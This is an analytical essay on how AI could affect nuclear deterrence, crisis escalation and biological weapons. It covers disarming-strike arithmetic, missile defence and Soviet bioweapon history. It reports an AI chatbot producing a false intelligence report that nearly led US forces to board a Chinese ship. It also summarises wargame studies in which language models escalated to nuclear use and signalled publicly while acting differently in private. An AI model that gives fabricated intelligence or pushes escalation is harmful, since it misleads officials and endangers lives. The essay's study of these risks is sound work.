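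Delaying retaliation might be enough if the attacker used the time to destroy the victim's weapons. Otherwise, as Fearon points out, the victim would repair its communications and retaliate later. States have also prepared for losing contact with their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system, Perimeter, to pass on launch authority if its leaders were dead, and Russia reportedly still has it.

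Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear weapons are simple machines by modern standards and that nobody can hack them directly, because they are not on a network. They see a weakness in the people who control the weapons. As far as the public knows, only the president can order an American launch, so killing the president could cause a dangerous delay.

### Missile defence

Missile defence would help an attacker by stopping the few missiles its victim managed to fire. Stopping them is very difficult because a missile from Russia or China reaches the United States in about half an hour, travels through space at roughly 20 times the speed of sound, and can release decoys that cost far less than the interceptors fired at them.

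Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when the defenders stopped about 99 percent of some 300 weapons. But many of those weapons were slow drones, and Israel is a small country. Most interceptors in space are over the wrong part of the Earth at any given time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 of them.

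President Trump announced a national missile shield, Golden Dome, in May 2025 and promised it in about three years for $175 billion. Winter-Levy mentions a figure of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Pimpale thinks AI could change these economics. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defence would have the advantage. That would require a hundredfold cut, but he predicts that military costs will fall only tenfold, which would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile.

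Even a tenfold fall in costs looks ambitious on Pimpale's own figures. Research, development and administration account for roughly half to two thirds of spending at the two rocket companies he examined. If AI did all of that work at no cost, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale also expects components to get cheaper, but manufacturing costs would have to fall by 70 to 80 percent to achieve a tenfold reduction overall.

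Nuclear weapons can also be delivered without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently partly because it fears American missile defences. Fearon expects that a near-perfect missile defence would lead other states to pursue similar weapons.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Destroying all of a rival's weapons is much harder than destroying most of them. If an attacker has a chance *p* of destroying each launcher, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all *n* launchers is *pⁿ*, as with data centres. The last column of the table uses 350 because China had finished or nearly finished about that many new missile silos by early 2025. Some may be empty, but an attacker who cannot tell which would have to hit them all.

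| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 350 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | about 1 in 60 million |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 70% |

Even in the best case for the attacker, with a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one launcher survives to destroy a city.

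Missile defence greatly improves an attacker's chance of avoiding retaliation. Suppose the defender has 100 launchers with one warhead each, and the attacker destroys 95 percent of the launchers and intercepts 80 percent of the missiles fired by the rest. Each launcher then has a 1 percent chance of getting its warhead through, and the chance of no retaliation rises from 0.6 percent without missile defence to 37 percent with it. Golden Dome could therefore worry China even if it could never stop a full Chinese attack, because it might stop the missiles that survived an American first strike.

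The launchers may not fail independently, though. If there is a 20 percent chance that one fault in the command system stops every launcher from firing, the chance of no retaliation is at least 20 percent, however many launchers there are. To lower that risk, the victim would need a separate way of sending orders rather than more missiles.

The attacker's mistakes can also come all at once. Suppose its intelligence is good 90 percent of the time, and each attack then succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. In the other 10 percent of cases, the defender's decoys fool the attacker and only half the attacks succeed. On average, each launcher still has about a 95 percent chance of being destroyed. But with 100 launchers, there is now an 81 percent chance that none survives and a 10 percent chance that around 50 do. An attacker might badly misjudge which case it was in, since nobody can rehearse a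 strike on another country's entire nuclear force.

### What the two sides disagree about

Part of the disagreement is about facts. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do decades of military research in a few years, while Fearon thinks even a superintelligent planner would fail because of physics, missing information and the number of things that must go right. No existing evidence can settle this. Fearon fairly complains that people can always invent another power for an imaginary machine, but his confidence that decoys and encryption will keep working is also a forecast about something nobody has seen.

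How fast each side can act matters more than the final limits of technology. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to hold because the defender can respond to new threats, often with cheap equipment. They admit that a very fast jump in AI could open a "window of vulnerability" before the defender responded. Even then, an attacker would have to build its satellites and interceptors, train people to use them and convince its leaders that they worked. Those steps would probably take years, so it is hard to believe Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months might be decisive, except perhaps in hacking.

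In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very advanced AI might give a state a decisive strategic advantage over rivals with today's AI, but not over rivals only slightly behind. By most estimates, China is less than a year behind the United States, so it could use its own AI to find and fix weaknesses in its nuclear forces.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches a similar conclusion about China. It says a deterrent buys time, which is useful only to a state that can improve its AI in the meantime. By this reasoning, Russia is more vulnerable than China in the long run, despite having seven times as many warheads in its stockpile, and the smaller nuclear powers are more vulnerable still. The warning seems reasonable for countries with small arsenals but less so for Russia. A poor country with thousands of warheads is still very dangerous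 to attack, and North Korea has held out with far fewer.

The disagreement is also about how leaders would behave. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust an answer that nobody could check, and launch hundreds of nuclear weapons based on it. Winter-Levy also points to American restraint when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons.

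Some strategists think a leader might accept less than complete success. They argue for *damage limitation*, which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible so that fewer hit your own cities, because losing two cities is better than losing 20. Winter-Levy says this has long been American policy, while most academics think even a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. AI that could destroy 90 percent of China's arsenal would change little if the academics are right about presidents, but it could change a great deal if damage limitation appeals to presidents in a crisis.

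Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles could also weaken the moral barrier to a first strike. An attacker could use smaller warheads, which might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, and he thinks states are willing to start wars that kill that many. But he counts only deaths in the country attacked. A leader would also have to consider that a surviving submarine might retaliate, and might not want to be the first to use nuclear weapons since 1945, even on a small scale.

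A state with much better AI might not need to disarm its rivals, because it could instead make a series of small demands, each too minor to justify a nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib expect such a state to win more wars abroad, so if America lost the AI race, it could still defend itself but could no longer police the world. Making these demands would be risky because nobody knows in advance which one a rival will consider worth a nuclear war.

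Present evidence favors Fearon and Winter-Levy's case against a planned disarming strike on China or Russia in the next several years. Fearon is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears the other may strike first.

### How fear alone can change nuclear forces

A country's leaders can miss a real threat to their nuclear deterrent or fear one that doesn't exist. Winter-Levy points out that if the United States got better at analysing the satellite images it already collects, China might not notice that its launchers had become easier to find, and so would have no reason to fix the problem. By contrast, everyone can see the United States trying to build Golden Dome, but nobody knows how well it will work. Chinese planners have to respond before they find out, because new missiles and submarines also take years to build.

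According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), a state that doubts it could retaliate after a first strike may diversify its forces or adopt *launch on warning*, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any land. Diversifying costs money and can start an arms race, but it gives leaders less reason to hurry. Launch on warning protects missiles from a surprise attack, but it makes the country depend on its sensors being right.

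China seems to be doing some of both. Its new silos give an attacker many more targets, which makes complete success much less likely, as the table shows. But silos don't move, so China's surest way to use the missiles in them is to fire before an attack arrives. The early-warning system it is developing would make that possible. AI is probably not the main cause, because China began building the silo fields several years ago, when few governments took superintelligence seriously. Longstanding worries about American missile defences and precise conventional weapons are a more likely explanation. Fear of AI would add to those worries, and Washington may see China's response as a reason to build more weapons.

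Other responses are more dangerous because they would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a government afraid of losing its leaders might allow more people to order a launch, or set up a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. The Modern War Institute's article suggests that Golden Dome might persuade other states that they need automation too, despite any promises about human control.

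A simple calculation shows why vulnerable weapons put leaders under pressure to fire first. Suppose that starting a nuclear war costs a country 100. Waiting costs nothing if no attack is coming, and 100 + *X* if one is, where *X* is the extra harm of losing its weapons before it can use them. Firing first then looks better only if the chance that an attack is coming is greater than

100 / (100 + *X*).

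If the weapons would survive anyway, *X* is zero, and even leaders who were certain of an attack would gain nothing by firing first. If *X* is 25, they would fire once they thought an attack was more than 80 percent likely. If *X* is 100, the threshold falls to 50 percent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out harm to people in the other country and the chance that a first strike would destroy some of its weapons. *X* depends on what leaders believe about their own weapons, so believing that the weapons are vulnerable lowers the threshold just as much when the belief is false.

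In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) argues that states with more confidence in their second strike are less likely to add AI to their nuclear forces in dangerous ways. If he is right, the United States would be safer if China trusted its own deterrent. Damage limitation works against that trust, because it requires the United States to keep looking for ways to destroy China's weapons.

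## How a crisis could run on to nuclear use

Two governments that trust their nuclear deterrents can still enter a nuclear crisis unintentionally. For example, the cooling system might fail at an American laboratory's main AI training site, overheating thousands of chips. Engineers might then find malicious code in the controls, and the president's advisers might suspect China. A nuclear explosion would still require several more mistakes or bad decisions, and people could stop the crisis at any of those points.

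### Finding out who did it

Investigators can usually trace a large cyberattack, but they need weeks or months. The NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and cost companies around the world billions of dollars. The American and British governments publicly blamed Russia in February 2018. Some attackers also plant false clues. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea made their code look North Korean, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

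In the imagined crisis, the FBI might tell the president after three days that it is 80 percent sure China was responsible. That is enough to justify a diplomatic protest, but a president who always retaliated on evidence of that quality would hit the wrong country one time in five.

Waiting is the easiest way to stop the crisis at this point, because the chips are already ruined and retaliation would hurt China as much next month as it would tonight. The president would feel pressure to act at once only if more attacks seemed to be on the way, or if China looked close to superintelligence and the sabotage looked like an attempt to win the race. The second possibility is specific to disputes over AI, and it could make waiting seem dangerous while the evidence is still poor.

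Uncertainty can also help contain a crisis. Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones in the Korean War, and the US government kept quiet about it, partly because it feared public pressure for a wider war. A president who can't prove who wrecked a data centre can justify doing little. But this works only while the public knows little, and the failure of a famous laboratory's biggest project would be hard to hide.

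### Computers that do both civilian and military work

An attack on a commercial data centre may do more damage than the attacker intended, because these centres often run military software alongside ordinary business, as Amazon's cloud did during the war with Iran. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reported that when the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's models in March 2026, an internal memo suggested that staff were using them in work on nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. That work could be routine, such as summarising maintenance records, or critical, such as helping officers to interpret a missile warning, and an attacker would probably not know which.

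Nuclear powers consider attacks on their warning and command systems especially grave. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed such attacks, even non-nuclear ones, among the extreme circumstances in which the United States might use nuclear weapons. Russia published a similar condition in 2020. A hacker who meant only to disrupt an AI training run might therefore disable something that American generals regard as part of their nuclear forces. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls this mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear systems "entanglement".

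A government can reduce the danger by running nuclear command and early warning on its own isolated computers. It could also tell its rivals this, but that would be awkward because it would amount to telling them which data centres they could hit without risking nuclear war.

Promises about human control only partly help. China and the United States affirmed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons (SIPRI, 2026), but this does not cover the software that shapes what those people believe. SIPRI also found Chinese experts warning in technical journals that military AI could intensify escalation and lead to nuclear use.

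### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American commanders received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and the error came from an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people who knew about it.

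An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the familiar format apparently made the mistake look like ordinary intelligence work.

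Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a passage in which two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said that military planes were in the air. Just before the planned operation, officials looked further into the report, discovered the chatbot's part in it and called the operation off. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

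Here, a chatbot's error passed through a human organisation and became a reason to use force against a nuclear power. The case shows one part of the path to war occurring in practice, although the dispute was not over AI.

One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. That mistake, made without AI, infuriated China but did not lead to fighting. But China is much stronger now than it was in 1993, and an armed boarding in the middle of a war is more dangerous than an inspection in port.

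AI lets an agency produce more reports. Suppose analysts write 1,000 AI-assisted reports a month, one in 1,000 contains an error this serious, and reviewers catch 95 percent of those errors. On average, one gets through about every 20 months. If AI lets the agency write ten times as many reports and the other rates stay the same, one gets through every two months. These numbers are invented, but the real rate isn't zero. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military had no common rules for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

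The remedy takes fairly little work. Before anyone moves ships or aircraft, a second analyst could trace each important claim back to the raw intelligence, which is roughly what the officials did at the last moment. Agencies could also label any passage that AI wrote. Otherwise several offices might ask their own chatbots to summarise the same false report, and a president could mistake the summaries for independent confirmation.

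### Little time and confident advice

Suppose the American president retaliates by disabling some Chinese data centres, China sends its mobile missiles out of their garrisons, and American satellites detect the movement. Each government has to decide whether the other is preparing to attack. Leaders who fear losing their deterrent would feel more pressure to decide quickly, and a missile's flight time leaves them less than half an hour.

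People have stopped false alarms in less time than that. In November 1979 computers at the American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because training data had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack and stood down. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported a handful of American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more missiles. He was right, and the likely cause was sunlight reflecting off clouds.

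Both cases depended on somebody who doubted the machine. Language models may make people less likely to do so, because they explain their conclusions fluently. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the answers, and relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that chatbots' tendency to flatter users gave people false confidence and kept them from moving beyond their existing beliefs. An adviser who already suspected Beijing might ask a chatbot how China had sabotaged the data centre, rather than whether it had, and get a persuasive answer.

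These studies did not test generals in a crisis, who might be warier than ordinary users or more tired. Staff can guard against over-trust by asking the question both ways and having somebody argue for the innocent explanation. Better still, a government with submarines or other forces that would survive an attack can refuse to launch on warning, which would give its leaders hours or days to find out whether an alarm was real.

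### When language models play the leaders

There is no public record of a leader relying on a language model in a nuclear crisis, but researchers have had models play leaders or their advisers in simulations.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games in which AI models led two fictional nuclear superpowers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game also had a small chance of replacing a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew that this was an accident.

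The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use against military forces in a region, while strategic ones threaten the enemy's homeland.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Tactical threshold | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Strategic threat | 64% | 36% | 29% |
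| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

Claude crossed the tactical threshold in 86 percent of its games but never began an all-out war. The 86 percent represents 12 of the 14 leaders Claude played, which is a small sample. Payne's scale ranks a threat of strategic attack above the use of a tactical weapon, so some of those games may have involved such a threat but no nuclear explosion.

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and, in the other, a wider nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The game turned each choice into an all-out attack. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once, in a scenario about fear of a first strike. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, objects that the accidents could only make matters worse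 and happened only after a player had reached the nuclear levels. Real accidents could also reduce escalation, for example if an order to attack never arrives.

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 rarely crossed the tactical threshold when a scenario had no deadline, and it lost every game against the other models. When there was a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75 percent of its games. Payne acknowledges that deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Still, this finding matters most for disputes over AI, because a government that believes its rival will have superintelligence by a certain date also faces a deadline.

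Threats worked badly in these games. After a nuclear move, the other side became less aggressive only 25 percent of the time. The models never used any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. However, every game ended with a winner, and the models may have treated each one as a contest to win.

A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), produced much calmer results. It used 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about building or limiting nuclear weapons. The study varied which country was making the decision, asked eight American and Chinese models every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, conventional threats or force, or nuclear threats or force.

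The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual use most often, 1.9 percent of the time, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

The two studies' results differ partly because Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts a whole game if a model used a nuclear weapon even once. A model with a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in about 28 percent of games lasting 16 turns, roughly the average length in Payne's tournament. That is still well below Payne's 64 percent, so the back-and-forth of a long crisis, or the goal of winning, probably made the models more aggressive.

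The models in the benchmark were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. That might be a fair reading of North Korean strategy or a stereotype, and the benchmark results can't show which.

Even the language of the prompt affects whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional country on the last move of a board game. The country had nuclear weapons, its opponent had none, and a strike guaranteed victory. The instructions said that the country's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians. Touchent ran each combination of model, situation and language 30 times.

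When the country was winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 percent of the English runs and 17 percent of the Japanese ones. Language made little difference when the country was losing. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English unless the country was losing, while GPT-5.2 launched nearly every time in every language.

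The language a model reasoned in seemed to matter more than the language of the question. In a separate test, Touchent gave Sonnet an English prompt and told it to think in either English or Japanese. Sonnet launched 93 percent of the time when thinking in English and 37 percent when thinking in Japanese. Without the instruction to analyse the problem in English, it had launched only 40 percent of the time in the same situation. An official could easily add such an instruction without expecting it to change the advice.

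Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons includes more about the victims, which may influence a model trained on it. This is plausible, but outsiders can't inspect the training data to check.

### What these games can and cannot show

Role-played games are useful for finding weaknesses in a model's advice on nuclear use. If the advice changes with the language, the deadline or when the model is asked again, nobody should rely on a single answer from it. The games can also help identify which situations to test before a defence ministry buys such a system.

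The three studies can't be used to estimate how likely an AI-advised government would be to use nuclear weapons. A model playing a leader has no family or cities to lose, and may have learned from fiction and strategy games that bold moves make a better story. Touchent chose the board game format partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. More importantly, all three studies leave out the people between a model and a weapon. A more useful experiment would give officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice, and measure how much the advice changed their decisions.

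The results are also becoming outdated, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek have since replaced the leading models in these studies with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and the DeepSeek V4 series. The newer models may be more cautious or less so, and their better scores on other tests don't show which. The old results may still apply to some military systems, since armed forces can be slow to update software approved for classified work.

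### Exercises with people

In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on much of the broad strategy, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. The game did not include nuclear options, so it can't show whether the experts would have been more reluctant than the models to use nuclear weapons.

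RAND has also run exercises with people, including its "Two Moonshots" sessions and a game called Breakwater. Players in such exercises can ask for better intelligence, question an assumption or suggest something the organisers hadn't thought of, none of which a model picking from five options can do. But there are few players, they know that nobody will die, and the organisers decide what intelligence they receive.

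### Are human psychology and present AI enough?

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin warn that present AI could amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

In *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, Slovic and Lin (2020) argued that the fast, intuitive thinking that helped our ancestors survive may be the worst way to decide about nuclear weapons. In *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions*, Quist picks out two of the mechanisms they describe. One is *psychic numbing*, in which people's feelings don't keep up with the number of lives at stake, so that 200,000 deaths feel little worse than 100,000. The other is the *prominence effect*, in which people choose whatever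 best serves the goal that is easiest to justify, such as national security, even if they say they value other goals just as highly.

In a survey that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, most American respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to a ground war that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. AI advice could strengthen such a preference if it presented a nuclear strike as a neat solution to a military problem, as Claude often did in English in Touchent's game.

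One objection is that leaders have had the same psychology since 1945, yet none has used a nuclear weapon in that time. Human intuition also helped Petrov, and the American officers in 1979, recognize false alarms. However, *The influence of psychological factors in the search for strategic stability* argues that deterrence has always rested on doubtful assumptions about leaders' rationality, and that autocrats and leaders who rule through personal power make the danger worse. More than 80 years without nuclear use is evidence of restraint, but it comes mostly from crises in which information arrived more slowly and people had written all of it.

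Some writers think the fear of AI is overdone. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* expects no AI system to start a nuclear war anytime soon and sees people as the danger. Slovic and Lin also worry about what people do with AI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, similarly complains that the public debate focuses on rogue machines, even though the chatbot in the ship incident was working under direct human supervision.

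AI could also improve leaders' judgement. A second system could have compared the ship report with the manifest and listed every claim the evidence did not support, perhaps before any aircraft took off. Software could help an early-warning crew tell sunlight on clouds from a missile launch. It could also translate a rival's statement within seconds and set out the innocent explanations for a troop movement that frightened staff may forget.

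The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found could be useful. If officials ask a model the same question 20 times, in different words and languages, and get three different answers, they know not to rely on any of them. If the answers agree, they could still be wrong, because copies of one model can all make the same mistake. No system can learn from examples what a nuclear attack on a country that could fire back looks like, because there has never been one.

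Checks like these need time and someone willing to listen. They would probably help most in the first days of the crisis, when officials are trying to find out who wrecked the data centre, and least in its last ten minutes.

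## Engineered biological weapons in an AI conflict

A nuclear-armed state such as China, Russia or the United States would have little obvious use for biological weapons if it were losing an AI contest, because it could already threaten to destroy its rival's cities. Biological weapons would be more useful if AI undermined that threat, for instance by finding the submarines and mobile launchers that the state relies on for retaliation. They would also be more useful to a smaller country that has no nuclear weapons.

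### Why a losing state might want them

The oldest argument for biological weapons over nuclear ones is that they cost less. A nuclear programme needs large, specialised plants, while a biological one can share buildings and staff with medicine and agriculture. The saving is easy to exaggerate, though. The largest biological programme in history employed tens of thousands of people.

Secrecy is probably a bigger attraction. *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2026) points out that a state can hide its work on such weapons inside apparently legitimate science. The effects may be delayed or ambiguous, and it is often hard to tell who was responsible. A government that expected its rival's AI to track every missile lorry might want a weapon that doesn't show up in satellite pictures. It might also hope to weaken the rival without being blamed.

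The most worrying motive is desperation. A government that expected a rival to dominate it permanently might want the power to make that rival's victory worthless. Nuclear retaliation normally serves this purpose, but a state that no longer trusted its missiles might see a biological weapon as a backup deterrent.

### Why most states would refuse

A disease used as a weapon can spread to the side that released it. When the Japanese army used biological weapons in eastern China in 1942, it reportedly made thousands of its own soldiers ill. This danger would be greater for a country that was losing a contest over AI, because the winner would probably be better at detecting outbreaks and developing treatments. An epidemic that began as an attack on the stronger country could kill more people in the weaker one.

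Some Chinese military writers have imagined biological weapons that avoid indiscriminate harm. War on the Rocks, a defence website, describes a colonel's prediction that biotechnology would let armies harm chosen enemies and spare ordinary people. Such weapons would remove one of the main reasons for restraint, but the prediction is weak evidence that anyone can make them.

Disease is also slow, and it doesn't damage chips. A state trying to stop a training run that will finish this month needs something that works within days. An epidemic could keep engineers at home, but it would do so in many countries, probably including the attacker's own.

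A secret biological weapon cannot deter anyone, but a government that reveals one admits to breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, which has 190 parties according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. A government could hint at having such a weapon instead, but a rival might ignore the hints or treat them as a reason to attack.

The nearest thing to a test is Iraq, which had biological weapons during the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them, even though it was losing badly. Iraqi officials later told United Nations inspectors that commanders had authority to use them if Baghdad came under nuclear attack. The United States did not know this at the time, so the arrangement could not have deterred it. The United States had threatened severe retaliation for any chemical or biological attack, which may explain Iraq's restraint. The coalition also stopped well short of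 Baghdad, so Saddam Hussein never had to decide whether to use the weapons while facing overthrow.

A state exposed as the attacker could face nuclear retaliation if the victim had nuclear weapons, and countries that had stayed out of the AI dispute would have good reason to take the victim's side. A state that is behind in AI needs foreign chips, customers and allies, and it could lose all of them over a weapon that had not helped it catch up.

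The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. President Richard Nixon said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Having thousands of nuclear warheads made the decision easier, but the same reasoning applies to every nuclear power that still trusts its deterrent.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union also had thousands of nuclear warheads, but it drew the opposite conclusion. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded the programme that the treaty banned. Much of this work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, who left for the United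 States in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose of their work only when they were promoted into an inner circle.

Soviet officials expanded their programme partly because they wrongly assumed that Nixon was lying and that the American programme was continuing in secret. Alibek later wrote that he had believed this for years. The Americans may have encouraged the mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had used a double agent to feed Moscow false information about a secret American biological programme. Historians don't know how much weight Soviet leaders gave this information.

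The Soviet programme had other causes. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist in the Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that genetics would make new weapons possible. Military money also helped rebuild Soviet biology, which decades of state-backed pseudoscience had badly damaged. An accurate picture of the American programme would therefore have weakened the case for the Soviet one, but might not have stopped it.

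The Soviet programme stayed secret until insiders revealed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In December 1991 Alibek toured American sites, found no offensive programme, and resigned soon afterwards. President Boris Yeltsin confirmed the Soviet programme's existence in April 1992. The programme had done little to deter the West because Western governments did not know how large it was.

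A secret AI project could produce the same kind of mistake. Suppose the United States announced that it had stopped trying to build superintelligence. Its data centres would still be running to serve ordinary customers, but the same chips could also train a forbidden model, much as one laboratory can work on vaccines or weapons. Chinese analysts might ask what they would do in America's place, decide that the announcement was a trick, and recommend a secret project of their own. If American officials later discovered that project, they would take it as proof that China had never meant to stop.

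Garthoff's story is also a warning to any government that thinks of exaggerating its AI progress to frighten a rival or make it waste money. The rival may believe the exaggeration and build something real.

AI should be somewhat harder to hide than Biopreparat's weapons were, partly because AI companies sell their products to the public, who can test them. The parallel with Biopreparat is closest for a government project that releases nothing or a company that keeps its best model to itself.

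Claims about a rival's laboratories still cause trouble. Russia used claims about American-funded biological laboratories to help justify its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. On 12 June 2026, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence revived those claims in *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program*, which announced evidence of American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent judged in *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia* that the documents revealed little new.

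The Pandora Report (2026), a newsletter from George Mason University's biodefence programme, was harsher. It found that the evidence amounted to four slides, none from a finished intelligence report and two taken directly from a Russian disinformation briefing. Russian state media promoted the announcement enthusiastically. Soviet officials seem to have believed in a secret American programme, whereas the Ukrainian story may be only a pretext. But a sceptical analyst in Moscow would now find it harder to argue against the Ukrainian story, because the head of American intelligence appears to agree with it.

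### What the United States thinks other states have

The U.S. State Department (2025) publishes an annual assessment of whether countries are keeping their arms control promises. The April 2025 edition covers 2024, so it predates the recent wars with Iran.

| Country | Assessment | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme, which it inherited from the Soviet Union and developed further | What happens inside military institutes that outsiders cannot visit |
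| North Korea | Has a national offensive programme, with some capability since at least the 1960s | Most details, since it has filed no treaty declaration since 1990 |
| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to do research for offensive purposes | Whether its leaders have ordered scientists to keep the option open |
| China | Had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and its military medical institutions now do research that raises concern | Whether it got rid of the old programme |

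These are one government's findings about its adversaries, and most of the evidence is secret. American intelligence was badly wrong about Iraq's biological weapons in 2003. The case against Russia is stronger than most, because Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet programme and Russia has never shown that it dismantled it. The U.S. State Department also reports that Russia continued an expensive renovation of a former Soviet weapons institute in 2024.

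The department's finding on China matters most for an AI conflict, but it is much weaker than the finding on Russia. The department says that China could probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work with possible weapons applications, but that is true of many countries with good biologists. It does not say that China has an offensive programme today.

### What AI adds for states and for small groups

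The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) breaks risk down into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and counts both intention and capability as parts of a threat. AI affects the threats from states and small groups differently because they usually lack different parts. A state with a weapons programme already has experts, laboratories and money, so the threat depends mostly on whether its leaders want to use them. A small violent group may have the intention but lack the skill, so AI could make a bigger difference to the threat it poses.

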